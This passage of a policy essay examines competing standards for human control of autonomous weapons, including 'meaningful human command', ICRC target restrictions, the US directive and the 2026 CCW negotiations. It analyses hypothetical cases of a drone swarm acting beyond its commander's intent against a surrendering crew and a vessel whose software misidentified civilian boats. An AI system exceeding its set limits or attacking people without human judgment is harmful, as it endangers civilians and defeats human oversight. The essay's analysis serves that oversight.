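The case for "command" starts from ordinary military usage, in which command is the authority to direct forces, together with responsibility for them, and control is the means of keeping their actions in line with that direction. A general commands thousands of soldiers without controlling what each one does, and remains answerable for the operation. If armies accept this for people, they could accept it for machines that understand orders well enough. The term "command" also avoids falsely implying that someone is steering the weapon.

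Britain made a related point in Geneva. It said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law, and that the critical thing was to keep human judgment in applying the law.

The comparison with a general leaves out much of what makes command over soldiers acceptable. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and they can be tried for obeying one. They also notice things their general never mentioned. Software can now detect some of these things, but it cannot be tried, so its commander lacks a safeguard that a platoon commander has.

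Command could also become a lower standard. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier exceeded one of its limits when it lost contact, and they treat this as a success. The same attitude would let the swarm's drones extend their own search area because the brigade had moved. "Command" describes what the commander does well, but a designer also needs to know what the weapon must never do without a person, and that question is harder to avoid when the standard is "control".

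### One formula or several

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2021 that no single rule for human control suits every weapon. Requiring a person to choose every target would take away defences that have protected ships for decades, while requiring only supervision would rely on operators who may be overloaded or trust the machine too much.

They are most critical of what they call boxed autonomy, in which planners set limits on area and time and then leave the weapon alone inside them. They consider this too permissive because a battlefield can change after the planners have finished, and enemies try to change it in unexpected ways. The same issue came up in the UN talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking states whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise judgment and control before a weapon selects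 its target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve three purposes for every weapon. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, somebody should be legally accountable, and moral agents should make the decisions that affect people's lives. The amount of control needed depends on the weapon and its use. The strictest levels apply by default, but states may agree on a list of exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles.

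The default rule determines who has to produce the evidence. Under the American standard, a department can conclude on its own that a low level of human involvement is appropriate. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, the swarm would be unacceptable until states agreed to an exception for it.

The practical weakness is that states unable to agree on a maximum area for any weapon would have to agree on a list of weapons and update it as the weapons changed. A country at war might not wait for an update. But a short list covering only missile defence would still be easier to check than a requirement for "context-appropriate" control, which lets each state choose the context and judge whether its own control suited it.

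### Targets that no weapon should choose

Supporters of a partial ban say autonomous weapons should never attack people, however well they track their commanders' reasons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

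The paper gives three practical arguments. First, such weapons would probably risk breaking the law in any realistic combat, because they might attack civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers who are surrendering. Second, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Third, armed groups or governments might acquire or modify them to commit atrocities.

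Better technology could weaken the argument about combat. If a weapon recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, the risk of unlawful attacks might fall. But the argument about misuse would become stronger, because a weapon that faithfully followed its commander's reasons would also carry out an order to massacre a village, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse such orders.

Opponents can object that the line is arbitrary, since a drone that destroys a tank also kills its crew, and that soldiers at an outpost might need automatic protection against an assault. The line separates targets that are easy to identify from targets whose status can change with a gesture. It does not rank the moral value of lives. Speed also matters less against soldiers on foot. A missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond, whereas soldiers walking at 5 kilometres per hour take six minutes to cover 500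 metres. The attackers can shoot from that distance, but a person usually has time to approve the response.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

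The vessel guarding the convoy attacks small boats that have fired on it, and any that are converted fishing boats are military objectives by use. Under the ICRC's rule, the vessel could attack a purpose-built gunboat on its own, but a person would have to decide whether to attack a fishing boat with a machine gun bolted to the deck. Many armed groups fight from such boats and from pickup trucks, so some armed forces would find the rule a handicap. It would also have saved the boats carrying families that the vessel's software misidentified.

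### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told states preparing for the November conference that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. On the last day of the expert talks, Türkiye stated for the record that the experts' text should not create legal standards beyond existing law or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

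The ICRC partly agrees. It said that control over a weapon's effects was not a new rule, because existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. This could mean that a treaty is unnecessary, or equally that states lose nothing by writing the rule down if they already accept it.

The better reason for writing down the duty to control effects is that states interpret existing law differently. One government might conclude that the duty to call off unlawful attacks forbids it to launch a swarm it cannot recall, while another might conclude that the duty ends when nobody can act on it. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC presents the restrictions on targets, by contrast, as additions to existing law, so a state could consistently accept a written duty to control effects and reject the restrictions.

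### The American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on 21 November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The department does not appear to have published the update that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 required by 3 September 2026. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, and the update may be late, or finished but not public.

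The update could change what the standard applies to, even if the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" stay. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile it directs. A program that gives a headquarters a list of targets might then need the same kind of scrutiny as a weapon. Just Security favors updating the present definitions over replacing them.

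### From "human control" to "control and human judgment"

The wording of the UN text changed repeatedly in 2026. In March the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Many delegations thought the proposed wording was too weak to protect civilians.

Campaigners had other objections to the text. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft did not prohibit weapons that inherently lack human control, and that it had dropped a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's August paper shows that the July draft again included requirements of this kind. But that draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and it did not ban targeting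 people.

In the last week of talks, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" no longer clearly describes the control, so a limit built into software could count as control by itself, as long as a person exercised judgment somewhere. Britain and Israel welcomed the change. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words. The word "meaningful" had already been removed, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

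The limits were also disputed. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements, which the December draft had included. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional, whereas Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair that day removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some states would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

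The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told states that the report included a requirement for control and human judgment. Austria said the result was "quite below our expectations" and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations.

The chair said the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, not on its main purpose. A weapon that chooses among a class of targets, such as any tank, falls within the definition. He distinguished this from a weapon sent against a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. So if the commander ordered the swarm to attack only the brigade's formation, a government might argue that the text did not cover the swarm, even after the tanks had scattered.

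The review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a legally binding instrument, including states that were only open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms. The conference ended early on 21 November, after overnight negotiations, with 128 states agreeing to spend two years drafting an instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

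The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can still block the result. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the conference, the ICRC still used the older phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

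### Tracking, or only a human presence?

A human presence alone satisfies none of the four standards. Someone who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up has no control over a weapon's effects, exercises no judgment, makes no legal assessment and gives no orders.

But none of these standards fully requires tracking. The ICRC's standard comes close to requiring that a weapon track the relevant facts, since people cannot limit a weapon's effects without knowing what it will respond to. It also lets people act on new reasons if they can intervene. The American directive ties a weapon's limits to the intentions of commanders and operators, but those intentions could be hours old when the weapon attacks.

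The UN draft of December 2025 mostly preserves the commander's decisions at launch, and the reasons behind them, by preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. It doesn't provide a way to act on reasons that arise later, unless someone can deactivate the weapon. The jammed swarm could meet every measure in the draft and still attack a crew that was surrendering.

Meaningful human command comes closest to requiring a weapon to track its commander's larger purpose. It is weakest when a commander changes her mind during a communications blackout, because even a machine that interprets her old purpose intelligently will be wrong about her new one.

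The experts could add tracking to the instrument without using the philosophers' term. The December draft already has a provision for states to test weapons in realistic simulations so that people understand their capabilities and limits. The experts could add paired tests, which the swarm would fail when a simulated crew climbed out of its tank with raised hands. The swarm's commander would then have to keep a working link, send the drones only where no crew could be surrendering, or leave them on the ground.
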